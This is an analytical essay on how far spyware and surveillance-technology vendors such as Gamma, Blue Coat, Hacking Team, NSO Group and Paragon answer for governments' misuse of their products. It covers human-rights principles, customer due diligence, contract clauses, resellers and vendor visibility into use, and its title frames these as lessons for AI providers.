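# Who answers for customer misuse: spyware and surveillance vendors, and what their history predicts for AI providers

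## The products, the buyers and the claim that the seller is not responsible

Surveillance vendors make and sell the tools governments use to monitor people's communications, devices and movements. Their main customers are police forces and intelligence services, which use these tools against crime and terrorism but also, in many documented cases, against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. Since at least 2009, people have disputed how far vendors should answer for the second kind of use. Companies that sell access to AI models, or to the computing power that runs them, now face a similar question.

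### What the vendors sell, and to whom

Spyware is software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer. FinFisher, a product line of the British-German company Gamma, could intercept a target's emails, social media messages and Skype calls, take screenshots and transmit every keystroke, according to a summary of a 2013 complaint against the company from Reporters Without Borders. Phone-extraction tools copy the contents of a device the police already hold, usually after an arrest or a search. Surveillance cameras film streets and buildings, and software can match the faces they record against a watch list or read the number plates of passing cars.

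Network interception equipment is installed inside a telephone or internet company's system, and its reach varies widely. In a written question on EU policy, *Η πολιτική της ΕΕ για τη ρύθμιση της τεχνολογίας επιτήρησης*, two members of the European Parliament, Hautala and Schaake (2010), distinguished a lawful interception gateway, which delivers the communications of individuals whom the police have identified, from a monitoring centre, which can follow a very large number of people. The Italian company Area sold Syria's state telecoms company a system in February 2011 that could collect data on web surfing, emails, online chat and internet calls, according to *Italian Company Agrees to $100,000 Penalty for Unlawful Technology Export to Syria* (2014), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that polices exports.

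One or more intermediaries often stand between the vendor and the government user. Export Law Blog traced one shipment of American network equipment from the vendor's facility in the Netherlands to a distributor in Dubai, and from there to the Syrian state telecoms company. When police listen in on a telephone network, the formal buyer of the interception equipment may be the mobile operator, which needs it to keep its licence. The spyware trade alone is large enough to make such chains hard to follow. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries.

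### The neutral-tool position

Between about 2009 and 2012, most vendors who spoke in public gave much the same defence, that the tool was neutral, the sale was legal, and the customer was a sovereign government which alone decided whom to watch. Martin Muench, who ran Gamma's Munich unit, was the bluntest, telling an interviewer that any product can do harm, including a can of fizzy drink or a car battery. He said that Gamma sold only to governments and obeyed American, British and German export law, and that once a system was with the customer, "we have no control". *Spy Trojan Seller on Ethics, Authoritarians, & 'Bad Guys' vs. 'Good Guys'* (Gallagher, 2013), an email exchange with Muench, listed Bahrain, Ethiopia, Turkmenistan and the United Arab Emirates among the countries where the company had ties.

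Others based their arguments on regulation or trade. Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German builder of mobile networks, pointed out in its *Response to lawsuit filed by Isa and Mehdi Saharkhiz* that interception had become a standard feature "at the insistence of the United States and European nations". Tatiana Lucas, who directed a trade-fair programme for the surveillance industry, complained to the Wall Street Journal in late 2011 that press attention would lead to American job losses by making manufacturers "gun shy", just as most other countries were about to start requiring interception. The blog post *All she wants for Christmas* reprinted her letter to mock it.

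The claim that the seller is not responsible has better arguments behind it than the fizzy drink comparison. A private company has no authority over police work and cannot weigh the evidence behind a warrant. A veto over targets would give it a power over criminal justice that no electorate granted. Police also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a suspect who learns of an interception will change phones, and sharing a target list with a foreign supplier puts cases at risk. The lawful uses are real. Barry French, head of corporate affairs at Nokia Siemens, told the European Parliament that interception helps police and prosecutors find criminals and terrorists all over the world, and EU governments demand the same capability from their own operators.

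These arguments establish that vendors should not run investigations. They do not settle whether a vendor should find out who the buyer is, check the buyer's record, or keep supplying updates and training after credible reports of abuse. A vendor can address all of these questions without running an investigation. The appeal to legality was also weaker than it sounded. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments coordinate their export controls, had no specific categories for this technology until 2013. A European vendor could therefore comply with the control list and still sell to governments with very poor records.

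### Iran and Syria

The first serious test came from Iran. In June 2009, during mass protests against the re-election of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Nokia Siemens confirmed that it had sold the country a monitoring centre in the second half of 2008, according to Index on Censorship's *Nokia Siemens aiding Iran phone monitoring* (2009). In Nokia Siemens Networks' *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran*, the company at first acknowledged only the monitoring of local voice calls, and denied supplying web filtering or deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic. Hautala and Schaake wrote that the gateway the company had also sold to Iran covered text messages and data calls.

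Two US senators, Schumer and Graham, planned a bill to bar companies that exported such technology to Iran from federal contracts, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Senators Want To Punish Nokia, Siemens Over Iran* (2009). In February 2010 the European Parliament called the hardware instrumental in the persecution and arrest of dissidents. Nokia Siemens replied that it had provided "very basic surveillance", similar to what every EU state used, as quoted in BBC News' *MEPs condemn Nokia Siemens 'surveillance tech' in Iran*.

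By June 2010 Nokia Siemens Networks had changed its tone. "We should have understood the issues in Iran better in advance", French conceded in the company's *Statement to the Public Hearing on New Information Technologies*. EDRi's *MEPs debating Human Rights for Internet users* has him accepting "a responsibility to help ensure" that the company's technology supports human rights. The company later confirmed that it had halted monitoring-centre work in Iran in 2009, had sold that business and would not provide such centres to any country. EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran* (2010) reports that it went on selling "passive" interception, which needs instructions on what to intercept, usually with a police warrant. The company had thus given up one product rather than refused one kind of customer.

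Two months after the hearing, Isa Saharkhiz, an Iranian journalist, and his son sued the company in the United States. They alleged that its equipment had let the authorities locate Saharkhiz by his mobile phone, and that his jailers then tortured him. The company answered that the suit came "in the wrong place, against the wrong party, and on the wrong premise", because the Iranian government had done the harm. Deutsche Welle's *Technology sales* (2010) also reported the reply of the family's lawyer, Ali Herischi. He agreed that every network needs lawful interception, but said that Iran had used the same device to intercept unlawfully, and that the vendor knew or should have known that it would. The company could deny liability to a particular victim without contradicting its statement in Parliament, where it had accepted a duty to take care in future.

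A seller could not easily claim that a sale to Syria was legal, since US sanctions prohibited most exports there. Blue Coat Systems, a Californian company, made devices that manage network traffic and can block web pages by category. In October 2011 the activist group Telecomix released 54 gigabytes of what appeared to be log files from Blue Coat devices in Syria. A spokesman responded that "Blue Coat does not sell to Syria". On 29 October the company acknowledged that 13 devices it had shipped through a Dubai distributor for an Iraqi ministry were in Syria. Dalek and Senft (2011), in *Behind Blue Coat*, a brief from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, identified devices at four more Syrian addresses and evidence of others in Burma. They also pointed out that the Syrian devices had been communicating with Blue Coat's own servers. The company said it did not monitor where such messages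 came from.

American investigators pursued the distributor, Computerlinks FZCO. Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) alleged that Computerlinks knew the goods were going to Syria but falsely told Blue Coat that the end user was the Iraqi telecoms ministry, on two occasions, or an Afghan internet provider, on one. Its contract required it to follow US export law and to name the end user on every order. Computerlinks settled for $2.8 million, the statutory maximum, over goods worth about $1.4 million. The freight company Aramex also paid a penalty, which was reduced because it cooperated. According to Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), its staff in the Emirates had forwarded shipments to Syria despite a company-wide circular on the sanctions.

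EFF, a digital rights group, observed at the time that Blue Coat presented the settlement as a vindication. Blue Coat (2013) continued to speak of illegal transfer by third parties. That defence is fair up to a point, since a vendor cannot easily detect a distributor's lie on an order form. But although the contract already contained the right clause, there was no check on whether the distributor's answer was true. Messages from the devices could have provided one. In July 2013, Powell (2013) reported in *Blue Coat Pushed to Meet International Obligations* that Citizen Lab had again found the company's devices in Syria, and also in Iran and Sudan.

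Gamma's claim of "no control" was the least credible. When researchers linked its FinFisher spyware to attacks on Bahraini activists, the company suggested that someone had stolen a demonstration copy (Worldcrunch, *Fingers at work, a symphony of contradictions*). Leaked company files instead showed Gamma helping Bahrain install spyware on 77 computers between 2010 and 2012, including those of human rights lawyers and an opposition leader (The Intercept, 2014). Similar disputes arose over the French company Amesys in Libya, the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team in Ethiopia and Cisco's network equipment in China.

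Newer vendors tend to advertise restraint. Paragon, founded in Israel in 2019, has claimed to have safeguards against abuse that its rivals lack. In *Paragon's Spyware*, Deibert reports evidence from infected phones in Italy that casts doubt on this claim.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The most widely used vocabulary for these disputes comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011 (UNDP, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 2011). The principles set a standard of expected conduct and create no legal liability of their own, but they contradict the neutral-tool position at two points. Under them, a company's responsibility goes beyond complying with national law, so a legal sale does not discharge it. The responsibility also does not depend on whether states meet their own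 obligations, which means the vendor is still responsible when the customer is a government.

What a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it must stop and provide a remedy. If it contributes, it must end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and provide or cooperate in a remedy. Leverage means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. If the company has done neither but its product is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, a term that expressly covers state bodies, it must still try to prevent or mitigate the harm but does not have to provide the remedy itself. A company without leverage should try to gain some and, if it cannot, consider ending the relationship. Ruggie (2016), who wrote the Principles, said that termination "must be an option", particularly for severe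 abuses where progress does not come in reasonable time.

Suppose an invented company, Alder, sells spyware through a reseller to an interior ministry, for use against drug traffickers. Alder has checked the ministry's record and found nothing alarming. A year later, a police unit uses the spyware on a journalist. The ministry has caused the harm, and Alder is directly linked to it even though it sold through a reseller. Alder should demand an explanation and use what leverage it has, for instance by threatening to withhold updates. Suppose instead that Alder reads a credible report of the misuse, renews the licence anyway and trains the same unit. Alder then seems at least to have contributed to the harm, and it owes the journalist a share in the remedy. If Alder's own engineers ran the operation at the ministry's request, Alder would be among those causing the harm.

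Although the product stays the same, Alder's position worsens the more it knows and the more it helps. The Principles give no exact test for when a company's link to harm becomes a contribution to it. The UN human rights office's technology project, B-Tech, leans towards the stricter reading. In its paper *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, contributing can include cases in which a third party uses the company's product to do harm. Criminal law sets a separate threshold. According to the commentary to the Principles, international criminal courts have mostly held that someone aids and abets a crime by knowingly giving practical help or encouragement, if this makes a substantial difference to the crime. Alder's training course might meet that standard, but a single sale in good faith would not.

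### Know your customer

Banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules are a more practical model than principles of this kind, which do not specify what a sales department should ask. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard in its recommendations (FATF, 2012), which it has revised regularly since. *Recommendation 10*, the central text, contains three separate duties (as published by CFATF, the body's Caribbean counterpart).

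A bank must establish who the customer is, using reliable, independent evidence, and which people ultimately own or control it. It must also understand the purpose of the relationship and, for as long as the account stays open, compare transactions with what it knows of the customer. A bank that cannot complete these steps must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and must consider reporting its suspicions to the authorities. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, sets out the American version in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, which requires banks to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer. FinCEN relaxed the rule on 13 February 2026, so banks need not repeat the ownership check for every new account.

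Blue Coat's case shows why it helps to distinguish the duties. The company asked who the customer was and received a false answer, and no one did the monitoring that might have exposed the lie. Purpose matters more in cases like Iran's, where the customer's identity was clear.

But the model does not transfer neatly to surveillance. The banking standard lists public administrations among the customers who may pose a lower risk and permits lighter checks on them, whereas for a spyware vendor they are the source of the risk. A bank can also report its suspicions to a government agency, but a vendor whose customer is a government may have no obvious authority to report to. Banking does offer one answer to the argument from secrecy. Banks monitor accounts even though they may not tell customers they have reported them, so confidentiality and scrutiny can coexist.

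### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Nokia Siemens confirms the sale of a monitoring centre to Iran | Index on Censorship |
| 16 June 2011 | UN Human Rights Council endorses the Guiding Principles | UNDP |
| 29 October 2011 | Blue Coat acknowledges 13 devices in Syria | Dalek and Senft |
| 2013 | Wassenaar governments add intrusion software and network surveillance systems to their control list | Human Rights Watch |
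| August 2014 | Leaked files show Gamma's help to Bahrain | The Intercept |
| 2016 | Citizen Lab publishes its first report on Israel's NSO Group, maker of the spyware Pegasus | Deibert |
| 2021 | Paris court indicts four Amesys executives for complicity in torture, which they deny | Human Rights Watch |
| July 2021 | News breaks that governments used Pegasus against dozens of journalists and activists | Human Rights Watch |
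| 9 September 2021 | The EU's revised Dual-Use Regulation enters into force | Human Rights Watch |
| March 2025 | Citizen Lab publishes its first report on Paragon | Deibert |
| May 2026 | Human Rights Watch reports continuing EU surveillance exports to abusive governments | Human Rights Watch |

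## Checking customers before a sale and writing limits into the contract

Blue Coat's distributor had to name the end user on every order, but nobody checked the name. In late 2011, soon after the log files from Syria came out, EFF proposed that vendors check buyers themselves. EFF's *How Technology Companies Can Avoid Being "Repression's Little Helper"* modeled the proposal on US export rules and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials. A company selling surveillance technology to a government would investigate the buyer before and during the sale, and would refuse to take part if it found credible reason to expect human rights abuses.

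EFF wanted a named person in each company to run the review and outsiders to verify it. The reviewer would read the country's surveillance laws and reports by the US State Department, the UN and human rights groups, and would consider how a government could abuse the product. The reviewer would also read the company's sales presentations and the buyer's technical questions and support requests. This was probably the most useful step, because the features a ministry asks for reveal something about its plans. EFF wanted vendors to refuse the sale if the government rejected contract terms on intended use and auditing, and to publish their refusals where they could so that other vendors could learn from them.

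EFF preferred that companies adopt these measures voluntarily, with regulation as the fallback. It had not joined the calls for direct legislation on surveillance sales, partly because it thought good rules would be hard to write. Its 2012 white paper, *Human Rights and Technology Sales*, limited the scheme to sales whose ultimate end users were governments, because a wider scheme might harm legitimate users.

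Errata Security (2015), a security blog, objected that a duty to know the final customer was unworkable because it would break sales through middlemen, who open markets that a vendor could not otherwise reach. The blog also argued that a small internet provider that wants equipment to defend itself against its own government cannot prove that it is not a front for that government. The objection is reasonable for network equipment, because the same box can be used to defend or to spy. It is much weaker for spyware, because vendors say they sell it only to governments, and even a large vendor may have only a few dozen customers.

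### Hacking Team's policy and its sales

The Italian spyware maker Hacking Team adopted EFF's test almost word for word. In its *Partner Policy*, a document for resellers, the company promised to review customers before a sale for "objective evidence or credible concerns" of human rights violations, EFF's phrase from 2011. It also said that a panel of technical experts and legal advisers, which it called "unique in our industry", reviewed potential sales. Hacking Team published a separate customer policy in 2013.

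In July 2015 hackers published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails and records. The Intercept (2015) found that the company relied on the law firm Bird & Bird to analyse, twice a year, which countries it could legally sell to. The lawyers listed sanctions and summarised the complaints of human rights groups, but expressly offered no legal assessment of those complaints. Their advice covered whether a sale was prohibited, but Hacking Team had promised to ask whether the customer was likely to abuse the product.

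When the reports about FinFisher in Bahrain came out in 2012, a Hacking Team account manager circulated the news as a sales opportunity, with a smiley face. The following year, Hacking Team asked the law firm Bird & Bird for a special review. The lawyers found no legal bar to exports but noted that the European Union and human rights groups had repeatedly criticised Bahrain over freedom of expression. Bahrain's defence ministry bought Hacking Team's spyware in 2013 and was still a customer in 2015.

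Sudan's intelligence service paid Hacking Team €960,000 for surveillance software in 2012, while the country was under a UN arms embargo. When a UN panel began asking questions, a lawyer advising Hacking Team argued that the panel had no authority over the company, which should be treated "like a sandwich vendor". The law was unsettled. The panel said only that the software "may potentially" fall within the embargo, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted, although Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the sale was a breach. According to Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack*, the company suspended the account in November 2014 and then told the panel that it had no active contracts in Sudan.

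Hacking Team had to decide whether to keep Ethiopia as a customer after a second report of abuse. In March 2015 Citizen Lab published new evidence that the company's spyware had been used in an attack on an Ethiopian broadcaster run largely by exiles. Executives suspended the account and asked the Ethiopian agency for an explanation. The agency replied that the target, the broadcaster's managing director, was a terrorist leader and not a journalist. The chief operating officer said the agency seemed to be complying with its own law. The head of operations wanted to close the account because the agency's clumsiness had exposed the product, but added that "700k is a relevant sum". The company restored the licence and in May proposed a new contract with more training.

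After the leak, Hacking Team (2015) told Human Rights Watch that it had ended all relations with Ethiopia earlier that year, and that the leaked files proved it had followed its policy. It reasonably pointed out that the files did not include phone calls or meetings. But in these cases the executives wrote down their reasons, which were revenue, legality and the risk of exposure. Hacking Team never gave an example of the expert panel stopping a sale on human rights grounds.

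### How NSO scores a customer

NSO Group's procedure is the most detailed that any spyware vendor has published. Its general counsel, Shmuel Sunray, testified in September 2024 that NSO sells only to governments, only to those it trusts to use the product properly, and only with the Israeli government's approval. He added that no regulations on these matters existed in 2010, when NSO was founded. The Thai rights group iLaw (2024) published a translation of his testimony. NSO's board adopted a human rights policy in September 2019 and a due diligence procedure in April 2020, both described in the company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021).

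Compliance staff first score the country by combining published ratings of human rights, the rule of law, political stability and corruption, from bodies such as Freedom House, Transparency International and the World Bank. A higher score means a safer country. They then grade the proposed sale from A to D, with D the riskiest. The grade depends on how intrusive the product is, what kind of agency wants it and for what mission, how many phones it could target at once and how long the contract would run. The score and the grade together determine the risk level.

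| Country score | Sale graded A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No go |
| 45–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No go |
| 25–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No go |
| 20–25 | Elevated | Elevated | Elevated | No go |

NSO also marks the foot of this scale "presumptively no go", and compliance staff may adjust any result in the light of other facts.

The risk level determines how much research follows. Staff can use press searches in the local language, questionnaires for the sales manager and the customer, reports from outside investigators and a local lawyer's opinion. The lawyer's opinion matters because NSO requires someone independent of the agency, such as a court, to authorise each use under a written law. NSO listed the gaps it looked for in national law, including statutes that do not define which offences justify surveillance or do not limit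 how long it may last.

If a police agency in a country that scores 50 wants to buy and staff grade the sale B (moderate risk), the chief executive, chief product officer and general counsel decide. If staff grade it C (elevated risk), a committee of the board must also approve. The committee also decides any case on which the executives disagree. It can reject the sale or attach conditions, such as extra training or a narrower list of crimes.

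In 2021 the NSO committee that approved sales had five members. Three were NSO's chief executive, executive chairman and general counsel. The other two were a founding partner and a senior adviser of Novalpina Capital, the private equity firm that had invested in NSO. NSO described the adviser as independent, but all five members came from the company or its investor. A simple majority could approve a sale.

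A country score also has limits, because it averages the past conduct of a whole state, while the buyer is one agency that will use the product for years. To offer reassurance, NSO said that most of its customers were in the European Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. But Mexico belongs to the OECD, and researchers have linked abuses of Pegasus there to two successive governments.

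### The business NSO said it refused

NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021. It said that between May 2020 and April 2021 it rejected about 15 percent of potential new opportunities for Pegasus because of human rights concerns it could not resolve. It approved about half of all opportunities without conditions, all in the lowest-risk countries. It valued the business it had rejected at a total of more than $300 million, and had a list of over 55 countries it would not sell to.

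These figures suggest that the procedure sometimes cost NSO money, but they are hard to interpret. NSO did not say how many opportunities the 15 percent came from. The value of a lost sale depends on the price NSO assumed and how likely the deal was. The list of 55 countries combines those barred for their human rights record with those barred for corruption or by regulation, and NSO could not lawfully have sold to some of them anyway. NSO also disclosed that Israel's defence ministry had denied it export licences in "quite a few cases". NSO did not give the ministry's reasons, which may have been diplomatic, but the company had been willing to sell to these customers.

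The report that NSO published in January 2026 no longer gave the number of its customers, or of those it had turned away or dropped over abuses, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. NSO had published the earlier counts voluntarily, so it was free to stop, and outsiders now have less information about its customers. NSO instead cited its contribution to the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by France and Britain to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. French and British officials said they had not invited the company, and that answering an open consultation did not make it a responsible actor. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now also disputed the value of the Israeli licence, since Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, among others.

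### Paragon and the promise to sell only to democracies

Paragon offered a simpler filter. In 2021 a senior executive told Forbes that "authoritarian or non-democratic regimes would never be customers". Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?*, published in March 2025, traced servers it attributed to Paragon and found suspected deployments in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. The list is incomplete because some customers hide their servers from internet scans. It looks different from Hacking Team's customer list, though Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence, is the most debatable entry.

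A rule of this kind can exclude governments with a known record without elaborate scoring, but the vendor cannot use it to predict whom an approved agency will target. Italy was a customer and would have passed most pre-sale tests. It is a democracy, its law confines spyware in criminal cases mainly to particularly serious offences, and a judge must authorise targeted surveillance. Yet in January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 users that it believed they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware. They included the editor of an Italian news site and two founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab found traces of the spyware on both founders' phones. The head of Italy's foreign intelligence service confirmed that his agency used the product but denied that it had spied on journalists or activists. Paragon reportedly cancelled its Italian contracts.

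Asked about these findings, Paragon's chairman said the company made sure its customers were "properly vetted agencies", a weaker assurance than the one of 2021. The Italian case did not result from poor vetting, since more research into Italy before the sale would have found courts, statutes and a free press.

### What the contract contains, and who can enforce it

Once the customer has signed, the vendor depends on the customer's promises. Vendors seldom publish these, but two sets from NSO are public. One is in a 2015 agreement to supply Pegasus to Ghana's communications regulator through a reseller, Infralok Development Limited. WhatsApp and Facebook attached that agreement as an exhibit to their *Complaint* (2019) against NSO. The other set is an excerpt from the standard clauses in NSO's 2021 report.

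The central clause states what the customer may use the product for. In the Ghanaian contract, that clause allowed the agency's internal use "and for the purpose that it is intended for", and did not mention crime. Vice's *NSO's Spying Contract Doesn't Limit Use of its Hacking Tools* found that the word "terrorism" appeared only in a list of events, such as floods and strikes, that excused late performance. NSO replied that its contracts with "our actual customers" all limited use to preventing crime and terror, but did not point to such a clause in this one. Vice acknowledged that a separate, unpublished agreement might contain it.

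By 2021 the standard clause permitted only the prevention and investigation of serious crime and terrorism. An annex defined both, and its definitions prevailed over conflicting domestic law. Otherwise, a government could widen the permitted purpose by passing a law. Ethiopia's answer to Hacking Team relied on this kind of widening, since the government had declared the target's political party a terrorist group. Customers also had to give a "representation and warranty", a formal assurance on which the other party may rely, that they would not target people for their political opinions. The "Representations" clause in the Ghanaian contract reads only "N/A".

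NSO could enforce one kind of limit in the Ghanaian contract without the customer's help. The system was to work only on Ghanaian mobile numbers inside Ghana, and on no more than 25 phones at once. These limits were part of the product description, so NSO could build them into the system it installed. They restrict where an agency can spy and on how many people at once, but they would not stop it from spying on a journalist in Accra.

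An end-use certificate is a signed statement from the buyer that names the end user and the intended use. The exporting state's licensing authority usually asks for one, and can refuse further licences if the certificate proves false. NSO's 2021 contract clauses add a similar certificate that the customer gives to the vendor. On request, the customer must certify that it investigates allegations of abuse, acts on what it finds and has a procedure for outside complaints. The vendor can treat a false certificate as a breach, but it is relying on the customer to vouch for its own conduct.

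The duty to cooperate has the same weakness. The customer must investigate allegations against itself and report the results to NSO. Each party must also provide documents and interviews to the other in any inquiry or dispute, even after the contract ends. A customer that refuses to cooperate with an investigation loses the right to use the system until it cooperates.

The Ghanaian contract gave NSO a narrower power. The service terms let it refuse support in cases of misuse or unauthorised use. The clause reads like a warranty exclusion, since the same sentence lists neglect and improper installation, and it does not provide for switching the system off. Withholding support could still make Pegasus less useful, because support included the updates that kept it working on new versions of phone software. Payment gave NSO less leverage, because the customer owed half the price in January 2016,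 35 percent when the equipment arrived and the last 15 percent once the system was installed, so only annual support fees remained by the time misuse could begin. By 2021 NSO's standard agreements let it suspend or terminate use over human rights abuses, and NSO said it had done so.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, such as damages that a court awards to a victim. The contract clauses NSO published do not include one. If a customer gave one, it would protect the vendor, not the victim, and might give the vendor less reason to vet customers carefully, because the customer would bear the cost of a mistake. The vendor might also have to sue a government to collect.

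Victims ordinarily cannot enforce any of these clauses. The Ghanaian contract gives rights only to its parties and requires all disputes to be heard in Ghana's courts under Ghanaian law. Even the complaints procedure in the 2021 clauses is a duty the customer owes to NSO, not to the person complaining. Most victims would never see the contract, because NSO says confidentiality prevents it from telling them what it found or even acknowledging that a government is its customer. WhatsApp, which made the Ghanaian contract public, sued under computer-misuse law and its own terms of service rather than under that contract.

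### How intermediaries get round both

In Ghana, the regulator signed the main agreement with a reseller, and NSO had a separate service agreement with that reseller. NSO knew who the end user was. But a reseller earns its money from the sale and has little reason to hold the customer to promises about human rights.

Longer chains of intermediaries can hide the customer or the vendor altogether. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), an Atlantic Council study, distinguishes brokers, who mostly buy and sell single components such as software flaws, from resellers, who repackage a whole product and often add training and support. The study draws on published investigations and anonymous interviews with people in and around the trade. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the market the study describes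 now has more than 500 known entities.

Bangladesh forbids direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. A vendor that checked only its immediate buyer would have assessed Hungary instead of Bangladesh. In 2021 Bangladesh bought a product from the Intellexa group, which makes the spyware Predator. An Intellexa company sold the product to a broker, a Swiss firm operating from the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, ten resellers handled sales of Pegasus to government bodies, and Mexican intermediaries wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and its maker, NSO. An official who read one of these contracts would not have known that NSO's human rights terms existed.

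Profits help explain why these chains persist. Participants in the study estimated that each broker adds 10 to 15 percent to the price of a software flaw. A reseller called MATIC sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau at a mark-up of nearly $1.5 million.

Better checks might have caught a lie like the one Blue Coat's distributor told, but they would not help when the vendor itself wants to keep its distance from the sale. Roberts and colleagues report that the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up its own reseller, InReach, in 2017 to promote its products outside Israel and avoid export controls. Hacking Team sold to Morocco through a company in the United Arab Emirates, but The Intercept found invoices naming the Moroccan security agencies, so the vendor knew whom it was supplying. NSO also helped its customer hide from other businesses. The installation requirements in the Ghanaian contract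 included an "untraceable payment method" and identity papers unconnected to the agency, so whoever took those payments could not have known who the customer was.

The study gives less support to the claim that vendors lose control of their products once resellers are involved. In its example, the head of Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor, said a client had misused an outdated version of the company's spyware. This complaint about a customer does not show that a reseller was at fault.

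Roberts and colleagues recommend a "know your vendor" rule, which would require brokers and resellers bidding for government contracts to disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies. They also propose voluntary certification, with faster licensing for intermediaries that pass a government check. These rules would help a government that wants to know where its spyware comes from, but Bangladesh would have no reason to adopt them because it needed the chain of intermediaries to hide the source.

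## What spyware vendors can see of their customers' use

A contract that forbids spying on journalists is of little use unless someone can detect violations. Customers will rarely admit to them, and most targets never learn that their phones are infected. Spyware vendors generally insist that they cannot see what their customers do, although they seem well placed to notice misuse because they build and maintain the systems.

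### Why a vendor may prefer not to know

A vendor that could see its customers' targets could stop some abuses early, but if it saw a journalist's number and did nothing, it would struggle to deny contributing to the harm. If it saw nothing, it could truthfully deny knowledge but would have no way to enforce its own contract. In *To Catch a Predator* (2025), Amnesty International pointed out that a vendor directly involved in operating its product could face liability claims when customers misuse it. Vendors are therefore keen to deny any such involvement. In 2023 NSO told the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, that it "does not operate Pegasus and is not privy to the data collected".

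Customers usually want the same separation, for secrecy. The targets, who would gain most from oversight, have no part in the negotiation. Unless a court or regulator demands records, vendors therefore have good reason to build systems they cannot see into, or at least to say that they have. But a vendor needs some connection to its customers' systems to keep the spyware working, so it would ideally have enough access to fix the product without learning whom it is used on.

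Not knowing the targets is a weaker defence than vendors have assumed. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 phones and other devices, and NSO argued that its government clients, not the company, had obtained any information. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held NSO liable anyway in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024). Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected NSO's argument because the federal hacking statute also covers anyone who conspires in the offence. She inferred intent from NSO's redesign of Pegasus to evade detection after WhatsApp fixed the first breach. Neither finding required NSO to know who the targets were. However, WhatsApp was suing over the use of its own service, and a vendor's knowledge of a particular target might matter more in a claim by that target.

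### Who runs Pegasus

In 2024 an NSO spokesman, Gil Lanier, repeated the company's standard denial that clients alone operate the system and that no NSO employee has access to the intelligence it gathers. The evidence against the first claim is strong, but there is much less against the second.

Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) gives the best account of how the system is run, drawing on manuals, training slides and testimony disclosed in the WhatsApp case. Customers keep on their premises the dashboard officers use to choose targets and the servers that store the stolen data. NSO runs much of the rest, including the servers that deliver the spyware and relay the data back. Its White Services department anonymously registers accounts, web domains and servers, with a separate set for each customer. Its Network Operation Center monitors customers' systems around the clock for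 faults and security alerts. Amnesty concluded that Pegasus cannot work without NSO's continuing involvement.

A vendor can run a relay without reading what passes through it. In its August 2018 product description, NSO told customers that its support staff could see security alerts but "cannot view any collected target or operational-related data". Amnesty International inferred that NSO must receive some automatic reports from customer systems, because otherwise it could not detect failed or exposed attacks. Amnesty did not claim to have found NSO staff reading anyone's messages. The product description is weak evidence that staff cannot view customers' data, because it was written to reassure buyers and may be out of date.

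WhatsApp's lawyers cited depositions of NSO executives to argue that the customer's role was "minimal", The Record reported. On their account, the customer typed in a phone number and pressed a button. In the filing, which CyberScoop quoted more fully, they wrote that NSO controlled the retrieval and delivery of data "through its design of Pegasus". A company can design an automatic process without watching each use of it, so that wording does not establish that NSO watched its customers' use. Judge Hamilton said the clients sent the infecting files, using NSO's installation server, but she made no finding on whether NSO could see the data that came back.

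NSO kept better evidence out of the case. The District Court ordered it to produce the code showing everything Pegasus did, including how it extracted data. NSO produced only the code from one rented Amazon server, and would let only Israeli citizens in Israel look at it. Judge Hamilton called this "simply impracticable" for an American lawsuit and imposed sanctions. The Amazon account was in NSO's name from December 2018, according to a WhatsApp filing reported by The Record. NSO said the server held no data after January 2021.

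The disclosed documents also suggest that a vendor can enforce limits on use without reading private messages. Before an infection, Pegasus checks the target's country code and current location against the customer's licence, which also caps the number of targets. NSO appears to run another system called "Abuse Prevention". Despite its name, it limits how often a customer can target the same person in order to protect NSO and the customer from exposure. NSO had thus automated checks on individual targets to protect its own secrecy.

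NSO also registered separate attacking accounts for each customer. When Amnesty International finds the same account on several victims' phones, it attributes the attacks to one customer, and across hundreds of cases it has never seen two customers share an account. If a victim reported one of these accounts, NSO could presumably work out which customer had used it without seeing any stolen data, provided it had kept its records.

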